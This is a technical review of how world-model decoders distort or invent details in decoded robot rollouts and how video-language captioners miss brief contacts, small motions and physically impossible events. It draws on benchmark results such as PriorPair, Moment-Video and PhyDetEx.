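Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, describe "object vanishing" in Dreamer. On five simulated robot tasks, small or thin objects that matter for the task disappear from the reconstructions or appear in the wrong place. A version they trained without a decoder, which learned to tell the latent states of different images apart, achieved the best scores on all five tasks. So the weakness was in the information held in the latent state as well as in the decoder's reconstructions. Burchi and Timofte (2024), in *MuDreamer*, report a similar weakness in DreamerV3 when unrelated real videos play in the background. Reconstructing the video takes up training effort, and the agent sometimes misses things it needs for the task.

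Squared error also explains blur. Suppose that, given the latent state, the same small object is equally likely to be on the left or on the right. Drawing it on one side gives an error of 0 half the time and 8 the other half (4 for the missing object and 4 for the false one), so 4 on average. Drawing nothing also gives an error of 4, but drawing a half-strength copy on both sides gives only 2. In general, the best image under squared error is the average of the images the latent state allows. With ten equally likely positions, each copy would have a tenth of the object's contrast, and people or captioners would probably overlook it.

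Dreamer can partly avoid this because different samples of the stochastic part of its latent state can represent different positions. The decoder then averages only over what a given sample doesn't specify.

With this kind of decoder, an object missing from the frame is often missing from the latent state too, so the frame can accurately depict a defective state. But the latent state also contains information that no frame shows. Dynalang's latent state has to predict text, reward and whether the episode will continue, as well as the image. In one example, the agent reads that the bottle is in the living room, and later predicts that it will see the bottle in the last corner of that room. Until then, the latent state has to hold that information, even though the images don't show the bottle.

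The decoder can also draw objects that the latent state doesn't encode. If every training image shows the same table, the decoder can store the table in its weights and draw it every time. This works only while the scene stays familiar. According to *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), DreamerV3's reconstructions deteriorate quickly on images unlike its training data. An unfamiliar object could therefore come out distorted even when the latent state comes from a real image rather than a prediction.

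### Decoders that researchers add for viewing

*DINO-WM* (2024) describes a world model that predicts the features of a pretrained image encoder, DINOv2. Its optional decoder is trained separately on encoded real images, and the planner never uses it. Planning got worse when the researchers let the decoder's loss influence the predictor too. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) follows the same pattern, with decoders trained on frozen features from V-JEPA 2 and DINOv2 to visualize the plans.

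A decoder used only for viewing doesn't change the latent states, so it can't make objects vanish from them. The states may well contain details that the decoder fails to draw. The decoder in *V-JEPA 2* is deliberately simple, with no random component, and draws each frame separately, which makes it more useful for interpreting rollouts. It also loses detail, and the paper attributes the blurry backgrounds partly to the decoder's low capacity. Blur in these frames is therefore weak evidence that the model's prediction was vague.

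*V-JEPA 2* also helps locate errors by comparing real frames, the same frames after encoding and decoding, and a decoded rollout for the same actions. Prediction can't cause a fault in the second set. If a fault appears only in the third, it starts with the predicted states, although the decoder may have made it worse.

The choice of loss also matters. In the hierarchical planning work, the decoder for V-JEPA 2 features minimized absolute pixel error instead of squared error, so its best prediction for each pixel is the median of the possible values rather than the mean. If a small object is equally likely to be in any of three places on a table, each place is empty two thirds of the time, and the median frame shows an empty table. Squared error would have produced three faint copies of the object. The same uncertainty can therefore appear as blur with one decoder and as a missing object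 with another.

The predictors behind these decoders can cause a similar problem one stage earlier. RoboJEPA's predictor is deterministic and minimizes the absolute error in the features. When an action could lead to two different outcomes, the predictor outputs a single set of features, which may be a compromise that matches no real image. The decoder still produces an image from such features, but its training doesn't determine what that image should show.

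*Qantara* (2026) describes a decoder trained on predicted latent states, with real frames as the target. It should handle rollouts better, but it could also learn to correct the predictor's consistent mistakes. If the predicted states always placed a block too far to the left, the decoder could learn to draw it further right. The frames would then be more accurate than the states the planner uses, and the mistake would not show up in a caption.

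Viewing decoders can also add things. If the training images almost always show a cup in a raised gripper, the decoder may draw one there when the predicted state is vague. Checking the decoder on real encoded images would be unlikely to reveal this, because the cup usually is there in those images.

### Decoders that supply the detail

The third kind of decoder is a video generator. The world model in *PAN* (2025) takes actions as written instructions, and a language model predicts the next latent state as 256 vectors. The decoder, adapted from a video generator with 14 billion parameters, then generates a segment of video from this state and the most recent frames. According to the paper, the latent states govern how the scene develops overall, while the decoder handles the fine details of appearance and motion within each segment.

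This makes it harder to read a plan from the frames. In the cup example, the latent state might contain only that the robot picks up the cup, not where its fingers go. A squared-error decoder would draw the fingers as a smear between the handle and the rim, which at least shows that their position is undecided. A generative video decoder picks one position and draws the fingers there in full detail, so the captioner describes a grip that the world model never predicted. The RoboJEPA decoder carries the same risk for the frames it generates between latent states.

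A generative decoder can also leave out parts of the latent state. PAN's decoder uses the previous frames to keep the video smooth, so it could continue a motion that has already ended in the new latent state. *PAN* reports no test that separates the influence of the previous frames from that of the latent state.

The paper makes a strong argument for training with real video. It argues that models that only match features, such as JEPAs and DINO-WM, can learn transitions that are valid in feature space but physically impossible. The worry is reasonable, but V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA control real robots, so their predicted features must track the world well enough for those tasks. Even if training on video improves the latent states, a viewer still can't tell which details in a frame came from them.

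Decoding the same latent state several times can help separate what it contains from what the decoder invents. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) masked parts of a video, predicted the features of the missing parts, and trained a diffusion decoder that received only those predictions. When several samples are decoded from the same features, according to the paper, what they all share reflects information in the prediction, and details that vary come from the decoder. For an imagined grasp of a cup, fingers on the handle in five samples and on the rim in five more would show that the latent state doesn't determine where the fingers go. Fingers on the handle in all ten would be weaker evidence that it does, because a decoder trained mostly on handle grasps might put them there every time.

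### Decoding quality and rollout length

The most detailed measurements come from *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024). MuZero is a game-playing program that plans with a learned model and normally has no decoder. Guei and colleagues trained versions with a decoder for two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and three Atari games. They decoded the predicted states after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps and compared the results with the real observations.

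In the board games, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few steps and were blurry by step 20. The Atari frames got worse sooner, especially for small moving objects. MuZero was trained on five-step rollouts, and the decoded Atari frames followed the actual game at five steps but not in much longer rollouts. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the errors levelled off after about 100 time steps. This doesn't show that the frames were still usable, because there is a limit to how wrong an image can get.

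Guei and colleagues also decoded states that came directly from real observations. In Breakout, the ball was missing even from those frames, which involved no prediction, so its absence from the rollout doesn't show that the model lost the ball over time.

The latent state can also hold information that the decoded image doesn't show. When the search in Gomoku continued past the end of a game or tried illegal moves, the decoded boards became too blurry to read, but the model's estimate of who had won remained accurate for about ten steps beyond the end.

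In Breakout, the decoded frames were mostly wrong unless the decoder's loss had a high weight in training, while the game scores stayed between about 330 and 385 with no clear trend. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick et al., 2020) had already found that a reconstruction loss left MuZero's performance about the same but made its model more faithful to the environment. So adding a decoder in this way makes the agent easier to inspect but also changes its model.

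Newer robot models degrade less, but over short rollouts. In *Qantara*, decoded rollouts remain coherent for all six predicted steps, but the angle of a pushed block and the orientation of a gripper drift after a few steps. In the simulation tests of *Learning What Actions Change*, the distance from real video was about a quarter larger for longer chained videos than for single clips, for both DreamDojo and Ctrl-World.

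Average image scores can obscure the errors that matter. For the T-shaped block in *DINO-WM*, decoded predictions from a model trained on 200 recordings had a structural similarity of 0.949 to the real frames, where 1 means identical. Training on 18,500 recordings raised the similarity only to 0.987, but raised planning success from 8% to 92%. The similarity scores are close because most of each frame is background, which even a poor model gets right. A measure based on neural network features separated the two models much better, with distances of 0.056 for the first and 0.005 for the second.

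Cui and colleagues ran a test closer to what a captioner needs. They used a model that scores progress towards an instruction to rate real clips and the corresponding decoded rollouts of ten steps. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.79). Using the scores of decoded rollouts to choose the best of 13 candidate actions raised success with unfamiliar objects from 24% to 66%. Some of the remaining failures occurred because different outcomes looked alike from the single camera, which even a perfect decoder would not fix.

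### Faults that are visible in decoded frames

The raters in *DreamTrue* looked for defects in the robot, the objects and the interaction between them. These categories, together with the other experiments, suggest what a viewer or captioner should look for. The same visible fault can have several causes.

- Objects vanish, or a second copy appears. The latent state may have lost the object, or the decoder may have failed to draw it. Small objects are most at risk.
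- Objects move without contact. They rise with a gripper that missed them, or hang in the air after losing their support. A bias towards success in the training data is a likely cause, but a decoder that draws the fingers a few pixels off can produce the same picture.
- Something jumps from one place to another between neighbouring frames. *DINO-WM* reports large, unrealistic changes within a single time step in videos from a diffusion model.
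- Parts of the frame are blurred, or an object appears as a faint ghost in several places. The prediction may be uncertain, the decoder may be too simple, or the state may be unlike anything in training.
- Objects change their shape, material or texture during the rollout. This can turn one object into another, so that a caption of the last frame names something that was never on the table.
- Positions and angles drift. This is the hardest fault to notice, because each frame looks normal and only a comparison with the real outcome reveals the error.

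## What captioners miss in real video

Captioners make mistakes even on ordinary camera footage, where no decoder is involved. They have the most trouble with brief events and small movements. In a robot's rollout, success often depends on these details, such as whether the fingers touched the handle and whether they held it.

### Frames against detail

*Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (Zhao, Liu and Kong, 2026) reports that 32 frames take up about 3,000 visual tokens in Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, and that these tokens account for most of the wait before the answer begins. Operators therefore often cap the number of tokens. The number of frames multiplied by the tokens per frame can't exceed the cap, so more frames mean less detail in each. *Efficient Frame Selection for Long Videos at Test Time* (2026) describes a system that meets such a cap. It extracts candidate frames at one per second, or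 faster for short videos, picks some at even intervals, and averages neighbouring tokens within each frame until the total fits.

Suppose a captioner has 3,000 tokens for a rollout of 64 frames at 256 by 256 pixels. If it receives every frame, each gets about 47 tokens, roughly a 7 by 7 grid in which each token covers an area about 37 pixels wide. If it receives only four frames, each token covers an area about 9 pixels wide. A token can carry some detail finer than its area, but the captioner still gets either a coarse view of the moment of contact or a sharp view of other moments.

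Whether it is better to lower the resolution or remove frames depends on the model. Zhao and colleagues found that, on densely sampled video, lowering the resolution reduced the accuracy of Qwen-VL models no more than removing frames did, but reduced the accuracy of InternVL, another open VLM, by 2.4 points more. UPS avoids the choice by captioning only the final frame, which gives that frame all the tokens but shows no movement.

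Some models lose information even earlier. Eight of the 16 open models that Zhao and colleagues examined combine every two frames into one set of tokens. With *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the frames, *W*₁ and *W*₂ for the filters that the model applies to them, and ∗ for the filtering, the result is:

*W*₁∗*x*₁ + *W*₂∗*x*₂ = ½(*W*₁ + *W*₂)∗(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ½(*W*₁ − *W*₂)∗(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

Only the last term depends on the order of the frames, and it is small because the two filters are almost identical. Their difference is between 0.5% and 9.3% the size of their sum. The tokens therefore hold roughly the two frames added together, like a double exposure.

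Encoding two frames together does little harm when they are a fifteenth of a second apart. At one frame per second, the gripper may be open in the first frame and closed around the cup in the second, and the tokens mix the two. On videos with more than two seconds between frames, encoding each frame separately raised the accuracy of three models by 2.4 to 3.8 points but doubled the number of tokens. Submitting a few decoded frames to Qwen-VL as still images has the same effect, because the model pairs each still image with a copy of itself.

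### Brief contact

If an event lasts *d* seconds and the captioner receives one frame every Δ seconds, the chance that at least one frame shows the event is *d*/Δ, capped at 1. A 0.2-second touch therefore has a 20% chance of appearing at one frame per second. At five frames per second, one frame is sure to show the touch, but a single frame doesn't show whether the fingers were closing or opening.

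*The Low-Frequency Trap* (Baskar, Cai et al., 2026) measured the effect with 2,190 simple 24-second animations. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which received about one frame per second, had to count how many times a ball hit the walls, a shape flashed, or a display switched to a new state that lasted until the next change. It gave the right number for 19.6% of the ball videos, 6.4% of the flashing videos and 37.1% of the videos with lasting changes. It reliably counted up to 12 lasting changes when they came no faster than once a second, but it never counted flashes reliably.

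When a robot grasps a cup, its fingers make contact in an instant, and then the cup stays in the gripper. A captioner may therefore infer "the robot grasps the cup" from a later frame with the cup in the air, which may not show how the fingers first closed on it.

Increasing the frame rate to four frames per second improved Gemini's accuracy on the ball videos only a little, to 29.3%. When Baskar and colleagues supplied three frames around each true contact, accuracy reached 68.6%. Accuracy was nearly perfect for videos with up to five contacts and close to zero for those with ten or more. These frames partly reveal the answer, since there is one group per contact. But a single grasp involves few contacts, so the result is fairly encouraging for a captioner that receives the right frames.

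A correct count doesn't show that the model located the events. At four frames per second, the model counted the contacts correctly but got most of their times wrong in 28.3% of the trials. Using a sequence of frames instead of video may explain part of this, because the model's reported times were much closer to the true ones with ordinary video input.

Real footage gives similar results. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions about events such as a falling object or a sudden change in a ball's direction. In a sample of the events, 88% lasted a second or less. People answered 84.3% of a 200-question sample correctly. Seed-2.0-Pro did best of the 34 models, with 39.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 20.4%. The scoring is strict, since a multiple-choice answer counts only if the model picks it under every tested ordering of the options.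 Newer models have come out, so the best current scores may well be higher.

Gemini 3.1 Pro improved to 38.3% at five frames per second but got no better at eight or 16. Missing frames also can't explain all the errors of the open models. For 300 of the questions, two people checked the frames that these models received at eight frames per second. They judged the frames sufficient to answer 278 to 291 of the questions, depending on the model, but the models answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly. *FastBench* (2026) also found that open models' understanding of fast, fine movements remained limited even when they received the decisive moments at 30 frames per second.

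### Small movements

A captioner can leave things out as well as get them wrong, because it usually isn't given a question that points to the relevant detail. In the *MotionAtlas* test (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each model described the movement of a marked person, animal or object in 107 videos. A judge model then answered 2,073 multiple-choice questions from the captions alone, and a detail missing from the caption counted as an error.

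Captions by GPT-5.2 led to correct answers on 36.9% of the questions, and captions by Gemini 3 Pro on 36.4%. Accuracy was somewhat higher on questions about contact, grasping and releasing, at 42.1% for GPT-5.2 and 43.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. It was lower on questions about direction, path, speed and rotation, at 34.2% and 32.0%.

These figures probably understate how well the models would describe a four-second rollout. Each model received 16 frames per video, and nearly all the videos were longer than 30 seconds, so the frames were about two seconds or more apart. Liu, Wang and colleagues also chose clips whose motion is hard to describe.

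Marking the target in every frame, instead of only the first in which it appears, barely changed the two models' scores. Cropping the video to the target helped more, raising accuracy from 32.7% to 39.9% in a separate test of a captioning procedure built on the largest Qwen3-VL model. Even with cropping, only 58.5% of the details the captions did mention were correct.

Cropping to the gripper is therefore an easy improvement to try with real camera images. With decoded frames, cropping gives the gripper a larger share of the tokens but adds no detail.

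### Captions checked against a simulator

A program can check captions of simulated robots without human annotators, because the simulator records where everything moved. *Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani et al., 2026) uses this to evaluate DILLO, a language model that describes the outcome of a robot's next actions before the robot carries them out. DILLO receives the planned actions and the vector that the robot's policy has computed from its current observation, but no images. It learned from descriptions by a teacher VLM that had access to the true outcomes and exact positions.

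For comparison, Gemma 3 models captioned the real outcome. They received the current observation, the future observation and three worked examples, so they did not have to predict anything, as in an oracle condition.

The first of two measures compares the text with the simulator. A program reduces both to labels such as "left", "up" or "approaching object", and the score is the share of labels that match. The second measure splits the teacher's description into separate facts, and a language model rates how well the text supports each. The table gives the scores of the 4-billion-parameter versions on three MetaWorld tasks and five groups of LIBERO tasks. MetaWorld and LIBERO are simulated benchmarks for robot arms.

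| Task or group | Simulator: captioner | Simulator: DILLO | Teacher's text: captioner | Teacher's text: DILLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 0.626 | 0.586 | 0.425 | 0.504 |
| Sweep-Into | 0.725 | 0.554 | 0.364 | 0.607 |
| Drawer-Open | 0.609 | 0.705 | 0.252 | 0.628 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.905 | 0.710 | 0.816 | 0.830 |
| LIBERO-Object | 0.877 | 0.587 | 0.684 | 0.723 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0.902 | 0.656 | 0.792 | 0.758 |
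| LIBERO-10 | 0.867 | 0.686 | 0.777 | 0.797 |
| LIBERO-90 | 0.713 | 0.650 | 0.713 | 0.650 |

Against the simulator, the captioner wins seven of the eight comparisons. Pappa and colleagues stress the exception, Drawer-Open, and conclude that the policy's vector predicts outcomes better than pixels do. One task out of eight is weak evidence for that. DILLO with 1 billion parameters wins six of eight, but the captioner in that comparison received only text and coordinates, so the result doesn't test vision.

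The captioner's high scores don't show that it perceives movement well either. Its published prompt also lists the coordinates of the gripper and the object before and after the action, so a model can work out "left" or "up" by comparing two numbers. Even with that help, it scored only 0.609 on Drawer-Open. The measure also ignores labels the text doesn't mention, so leaving out the object's movement doesn't lower the score. A model can also score well by guessing. On Sweep-Into, the same model reached 0.687 without the future observation or any examples, compared with 0.725 with both.

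The LIBERO scores against the simulator may be wrong. An appendix reports the same numbers, to three decimals, for another measure, which compares the labels in each text with those in the teacher's text, so at least one set is presumably a mistake. The LIBERO-90 row in the table is also the same for both measures. The captioner's MetaWorld scores, from 0.609 to 0.725, are more dependable.

On the second measure, DILLO leads in six of the eight comparisons. This may reflect its training more than its accuracy, since it learned to reproduce the teacher's choice of facts and wording, while the captioner was given three examples. The captioner's score falls to 0.252 on Drawer-Open, probably partly because of omissions, which do lower this score.

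The experiments give better support for DILLO as a fast filter. It labels each of five candidate action sequences positive or negative, and the robot carries out one labeled positive. With the larger version, average success rose from 73% to 85% on the MetaWorld tasks (20 attempts per task) and from 74.7% to 78.9% on LIBERO. A decision took 0.38 seconds, compared with 3.7 seconds for FOREWARN. A version that learned only the labels, without descriptions, reached 72.2% on LIBERO, so learning to write the descriptions seems to improve the labels.

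Pappa and colleagues also showed ten researchers images from before and after an action and asked whether the action had helped. On LIBERO, their answers matched the teacher's labels 69.5% of the time. Either some of the labels are wrong, or two images often aren't enough for even experts to judge an action.

### The pull towards a coherent story

Some omissions may instead come from a "narrative prior", which *NOAH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes as a tendency of video models to favour a coherent story over what the frames show. In one example, the caption of a vacuum cleaner advertisement leaves out a shot of a noise meter. In another, the caption of a resort advertisement includes an invented event that links two separate scenes.

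To measure this, they took 1,000 videos with at least four events each and inserted a clip from an unrelated video. The clip went at the start, middle or end, and its similarity to the rest of the video was high, medium or low. This gave nine versions of each video, or 9,000 in total. The clip was at least an eighth as long as the original video, so that frame sampling wouldn't skip it. GPT-4o compared each caption with a list of the true events. The table gives the results for some of the models.

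| Model | Captions with an invented event | Share of events invented | Original events omitted | Inserted events omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.2% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 13.6% | 26.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 70.5% | 24.7% | 39.3% | 34.4% |
| Video-LLaVA | 76.6% | 52.4% | 78.2% | 85.9% |

If a pull towards coherence were the main cause of omissions, captions would omit the inserted event more often than the original ones. GPT-4o's captions clearly do, and Gemini's do slightly. Qwen2.5-VL's captions omit the original events more often, so its omissions probably have more to do with general incompleteness. The rates also depend on the judge. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share of inserted events missing from GPT-4o's captions falls from 40.1% to 32.5%.

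Lee and colleagues also ran a controlled test on three older open models. LLaVA-NeXT-Video omitted the clip's event in 68.4% of captions when it received the clip alone, and in 83.0% when the clip was part of the longer video. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to the narrative prior. But the model received eight frames of the clip in the first case and only one in the second, which could explain the increase without any preference for coherence.

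The evidence on invented events is cleaner, because the researchers kept all eight frames of the original video and added only one from the clip. The share of invented events rose in all three models, but only by 1.6 to 4 percentage points. Even this increase doesn't by itself show that the models prefer coherent stories, because a foreign frame is also harder to interpret than a continuous scene.

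More frames help some models. mPLUG-Owl3 omitted the inserted event 57.2% of the time when it received 8 frames and 33.6% when it received 64. LLaVA-NeXT-Video stayed at about 75% regardless of the number of frames. LLaVA-OneVision omitted the event more often when the inserted clip closely resembled the rest of the video. This is worrying for robot footage because a failed grasp looks much like a successful one.

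In Moment-Video, Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested how much a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, can answer from context. When they removed every frame that showed the decisive event for 300 questions, its accuracy fell from 30.7% to 15.7%, so it still gave about half as many correct answers as before. Robot rollouts also offer plenty of context, since a reach normally leads to a grasp and then a lift. If the fingers slip off the handle and catch the rim on a second try, a caption that reports one smooth grasp would still fit most of the frames.

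## Why captioners describe impossible events as normal

Decoded frames can show impossible events, such as a cup passing through the wall of a bin or rising with a gripper that missed it. Researchers call such video physically implausible. A normalising caption reports the ordinary event the scene suggests instead of the impossible or unexpected one in the frames.

*PhyDetEx* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a generated video in which a dolphin hangs above the sea at an almost constant height. Two VLMs, LLaVA-OneVision and MiniCPM-V, described a dolphin jumping out of the water and judged the motion plausible. A similar error in a robot video would be to write "the robot lifts the cup" for frames in which the cup floats up beside the gripper. That caption would leave out the floating, which is the clearest sign that the rollout is wrong.

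One explanation is that VLMs learn mostly from real footage, where a dolphin in the air is always jumping. *From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this "Semantic Prior Dominance", meaning that the model's expectations about a scene outweigh what the frames show. The captioner could also be getting too few frames, or too little detail, to register that the dolphin isn't falling. A better prompt might correct the model's expectations, but it can't supply missing frames or detail.

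### Warning the model that a video may be generated

Wang and colleagues tested the role of expectation by varying the prompt on the same videos. They asked five VLMs whether the motion in a video "adheres to the real world", with a yes or no and an explanation. In one version of the prompt, they gave no information about the video's source. In the second they added that AI may have generated it, and in the third they stated that AI did generate it. They used 535 generated videos that break physical laws and 650 real videos, all from the Impossible Videos benchmark. The table gives the share of impossible videos that each model recognized, then the share of real videos that it accepted.

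| Model | No warning | "May be generated" | "Is generated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 (8B) | 52% / 77% | 69% / 75% | 87% / 48% |
| InternVL2.5 (26B) | 65% / 78% | 82% / 60% | 90% / 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 53% / 74% | 62% / 72% | 65% / 70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (32B) | 46% / 95% | 53% / 87% | 61% / 82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 51% / 88% | 50% / 89% | 56% / 87% |

With the larger InternVL model, the strongest warning raised recognition of impossible videos by 25 points and lowered accuracy on real ones by 26. The average of the two stayed at about 71%, so the model answered "no" more often without getting better at telling the videos apart. The milder warning helped the smaller InternVL model more, raising recognition of impossible videos by 17 points and lowering accuracy on real ones by only two. Neither warning changed the largest Qwen model's results much.

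The strongest warning was false for every real video in the test, so some of the lost accuracy may come from models relying on the prompt more than the frames. The Qwen figures are also less certain than the others. The main comparison in *PhyDetEx* reports 65% and 70% for the 7-billion-parameter version without a warning, but those are the same figures reported here for that version with the strongest warning.

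Bayes' rule shows how a change of expectation alone could produce this trade:

odds of a violation after watching = odds before watching × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the visual evidence if there was a violation, divided by its probability if there wasn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this ratio is 50. If one video in 1,000 contains a violation, the evidence raises the odds of a violation from 1:999 to 50:999, a probability of about 5%, so "nothing unusual" is still the better answer. If three videos in ten contain a violation, the same evidence raises the odds from 3:7 to 150:7, a probability of about 96%.

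The higher expectation also causes false alarms. If an ordinary video contains an odd shadow that is three times as likely to appear when there is a violation, the probability of a violation is 0.3% with the lower expectation and 56% with the higher one. This toy case shows that the pattern in the InternVL results could arise without any improvement in vision, though it doesn't show that VLMs calculate odds.

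An expected rate of one violation in 1,000 is reasonable for camera footage but can be far too low for decoded frames, as it was for DreamTrue's videos of altered arm movements before its extra training.

### Pairs of videos that differ in one event

Since a model can trade one kind of accuracy for the other, a good test needs a score that doesn't reward giving the same answer every time. Zhao and colleagues built PriorPair for this purpose. It contains 828 pairs of roughly four-second videos, including 168 pairs for testing. The videos in each pair show similar scenes, but events unfold as expected in only one. Experts made the unexpected version by reordering clips, erasing objects, or using a video generator.

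In 127 of the test pairs, the second video shows something impossible, and the model has to judge whether each video is physically valid. In the other 41, both videos are possible, but the expected event happens in only one. For instance, a foot swings past a football, or a hammer hits glass without breaking it. For these pairs, the model has to judge whether the event occurred.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it is right about both videos. Always giving the expected answer scores zero, and flipping a coin for each video scores 25% on average. GPT-4o scored 31% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33%, the best results among the models without special training. The table breaks these scores down by what goes wrong in the second video.

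| Second video of the pair | Test pairs | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action jumps between moments | 17 | 18% | 12% |
| Effect comes before its cause | 17 | 18% | 35% |
| Object appears or vanishes | 9 | 0% | 0% |
| Object changes into another, or changes shape or number | 10 | 80% | 60% |
| Motion lacks a cause or defies gravity | 49 | 27% | 39% |
| Material or boundary behaves impossibly | 25 | 32% | 36% |
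| Contact narrowly fails to happen | 22 | 32% | 23% |
| Action lacks its usual result | 19 | 53% | 42% |

The zeros are worrying for anyone captioning decoded frames, because vanishing objects are a typical fault of decoders. But nine pairs is a small sample, and a model with a true score of 28% would still get all nine wrong about one time in twenty.

Both models did much better when one thing turned into another, such as a dog becoming a sheep. This may be because nothing ordinary in real footage looks like such a change, whereas objects often leave the frame. That would fit the idea that expectations cause the errors, but ten pairs are too few to be sure.

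Near misses may matter most for robots. In one example, a hand stops short of a cabinet handle, leaving a clearly visible gap, but an untrained model described the hand as grasping the handle. A captioner that makes this mistake on a rollout would describe a failed grasp as successful, even when nothing impossible happens in the frames.

The best-known case in the paper involves a ball and a row of dominoes. In one video, the dominoes fall although the ball never touches them, and GPT-4o attributed the fall to kinetic energy transferred from the ball. In another, the ball rolls past and the dominoes stay up, but the model still reported the usual outcome.

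Zhao and colleagues then ran two small trials with VideoLLaMA3, an open VLM. When asked about the positions in a single frame, the model correctly reported a gap between the ball and the dominoes, which it denied when asked about the video. They conclude that the model had access to the decisive evidence but its expectations overrode it. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the single-frame question gives the model one image to process instead of a whole video and also directs it to the gap. The trial shows that VideoLLaMA3 can detect such a gap, but the information may have been lost when it processed the whole video.

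In the second trial, they trained the model on physics questions, and its rationalising got worse. It used correct physical concepts to give a more elaborate account of a collision that never happened. For each trial, they show one example and report no error rates.

A larger experiment found that physics training had a smaller effect. In *VideoHallu*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 1,000 physics questions about real videos. Its accuracy on their questions about generated videos rose from 51.0% to 52.2%. Training on 800 questions about generated videos with visible faults raised it to 53.4%, also a small gain.

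### How much is expectation and how much is vision

Zhao and colleagues tried to remove the bias towards answering "normal" by training two open models on the other 660 pairs. If expectation were the only problem, a model without this bias should be able to tell the videos apart. The models learned to write what they observed, then an explanation, then a verdict. Both videos in a pair always contributed to the same training update.

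Training worked fairly well on PriorPair. Before it, InternVL2.5 with 8 billion parameters got 99% of the expected events right and 13% of the impossible or unexpected ones. Afterwards the figures were 92% and 51%, and its score on whole pairs rose from 13% to 46%.

The same models did much worse on IntPhys 2, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes. It tests whether models can detect impossible events, such as a hidden object ceasing to exist or one solid object passing through another. The test set has 506 possible and 506 impossible videos.

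| Model | Possible videos | Impossible videos | All videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5, untrained | 93.5% | 6.9% | 50.2% |
| InternVL2.5, trained on pairs | 45.5% | 56.7% | 51.1% |
| VideoLLaMA3, untrained | 80.2% | 17.8% | 49.0% |
| VideoLLaMA3, trained on pairs | 54.7% | 49.8% | 52.3% |

The training removed most of the bias towards answering "possible", but overall accuracy stayed close to 50%. With 1,012 videos, chance alone typically moves a score by about 1.6 percentage points, so even 52.3% is weak evidence of any ability. Zhao and colleagues correctly report that the reduction in bias carries over to new tasks. The result also suggests that the models could not see the violations in these scenes, and that the bias had hidden this. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, so changing the models' prior expectations could not help. Asking the untrained models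 to describe the video before judging it made no consistent difference either.

The training results also raise doubts that these errors have a single cause. Training InternVL2.5 only on impossible events improved its score on those pairs but lowered its score on merely unexpected events from 37% to 29%. Training only on unexpected events raised that score to 63% but lowered the score on impossible events from 5.5% to 1.6%. Training on both kinds of event improved both scores. If all these errors came from relying on expectations over the frames, training on either kind of event should have improved the score on the other.

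Wang and colleagues got a clearer improvement by training Qwen2.5-VL on 2,588 pairs of real and generated videos. They tested it on 500 other videos. Of the 250 plausible ones, 102 were also generated, so a model couldn't succeed just by spotting generated video. The trained model recognized 76% of the implausible videos, up from 57% before training, and accepted 89% of the plausible ones, up from 86%. The implausible test videos came from different generators than the training videos, so the model had learned more than the quirks of one generator.

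The model is sensitive to the mix of training videos, though. A variant trained only on the implausible videos rejected every video in the Impossible Videos test, including the real ones. Another, trained with unmatched videos in place of some of the pairs, recognized only 2.4% of the impossible videos in the test.

Evidence about vision also comes from inside the models. In *GTASA*, Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu (2026) made videos of people with a modified version of the game GTA San Andreas, which recorded everyone's exact position in every frame. They then trained small classifiers to read facts about the scene from the output of six vision encoders, including those of Qwen3-VL, VideoLLaMA3 and InternVL2.5. With these three encoders, the classifiers correctly identified one person's distance from the camera (near, medium or far) 77% to 78% of the time. They identified the distance between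 two people, also in three classes, only 45% to 49% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. They identified which of two people was closer to the camera 52% to 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

Whether fingers touch a handle is also a relation between two things, so this result suggests that the captioner's language model may receive little usable information about it. The test can't prove this, because the information may be present in a form that a small classifier can't extract. The test also involved people in a game, which is a very different scene from a gripper and a cup.

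V-JEPA 2's encoder, which some latent world models build on, captured motion better than the three VLM encoders. Classifiers using its output were right 89% of the time about whether anyone had moved, compared with 61% to 73% for those using the VLM encoders. A world model may therefore represent movements that a captioner has trouble detecting.

### Missing the event, leaving it out or explaining it away

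A caption can make an impossible event seem normal for several reasons. The captioner may fail to detect the event, detect it but not mention it, or invent an ordinary cause, such as a hidden support for a floating cup. An invented cause misleads readers most because it makes the caption look like the result of careful observation.

PriorPair gives some idea of how common these failures are, because the models had to write down their observations before giving a verdict. Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether InternVL2.5's observations included the decisive facts. The counts below are calculated from their percentages for the 127 impossible videos.

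| Answer to an impossible video | Untrained | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the event and calls it invalid | 3 | 34 |
| Describes the event but calls it valid | 6 | 5 |
| Doesn't describe the event but calls the video invalid | 4 | 22 |
| Doesn't describe the event and calls the video valid | 114 | 66 |

The untrained model described the impossible event in only nine of 127 cases, and in six of those it still judged the video valid. The paper reports this explaining away as a 66.7% error rate, but that figure is based on only those nine answers.

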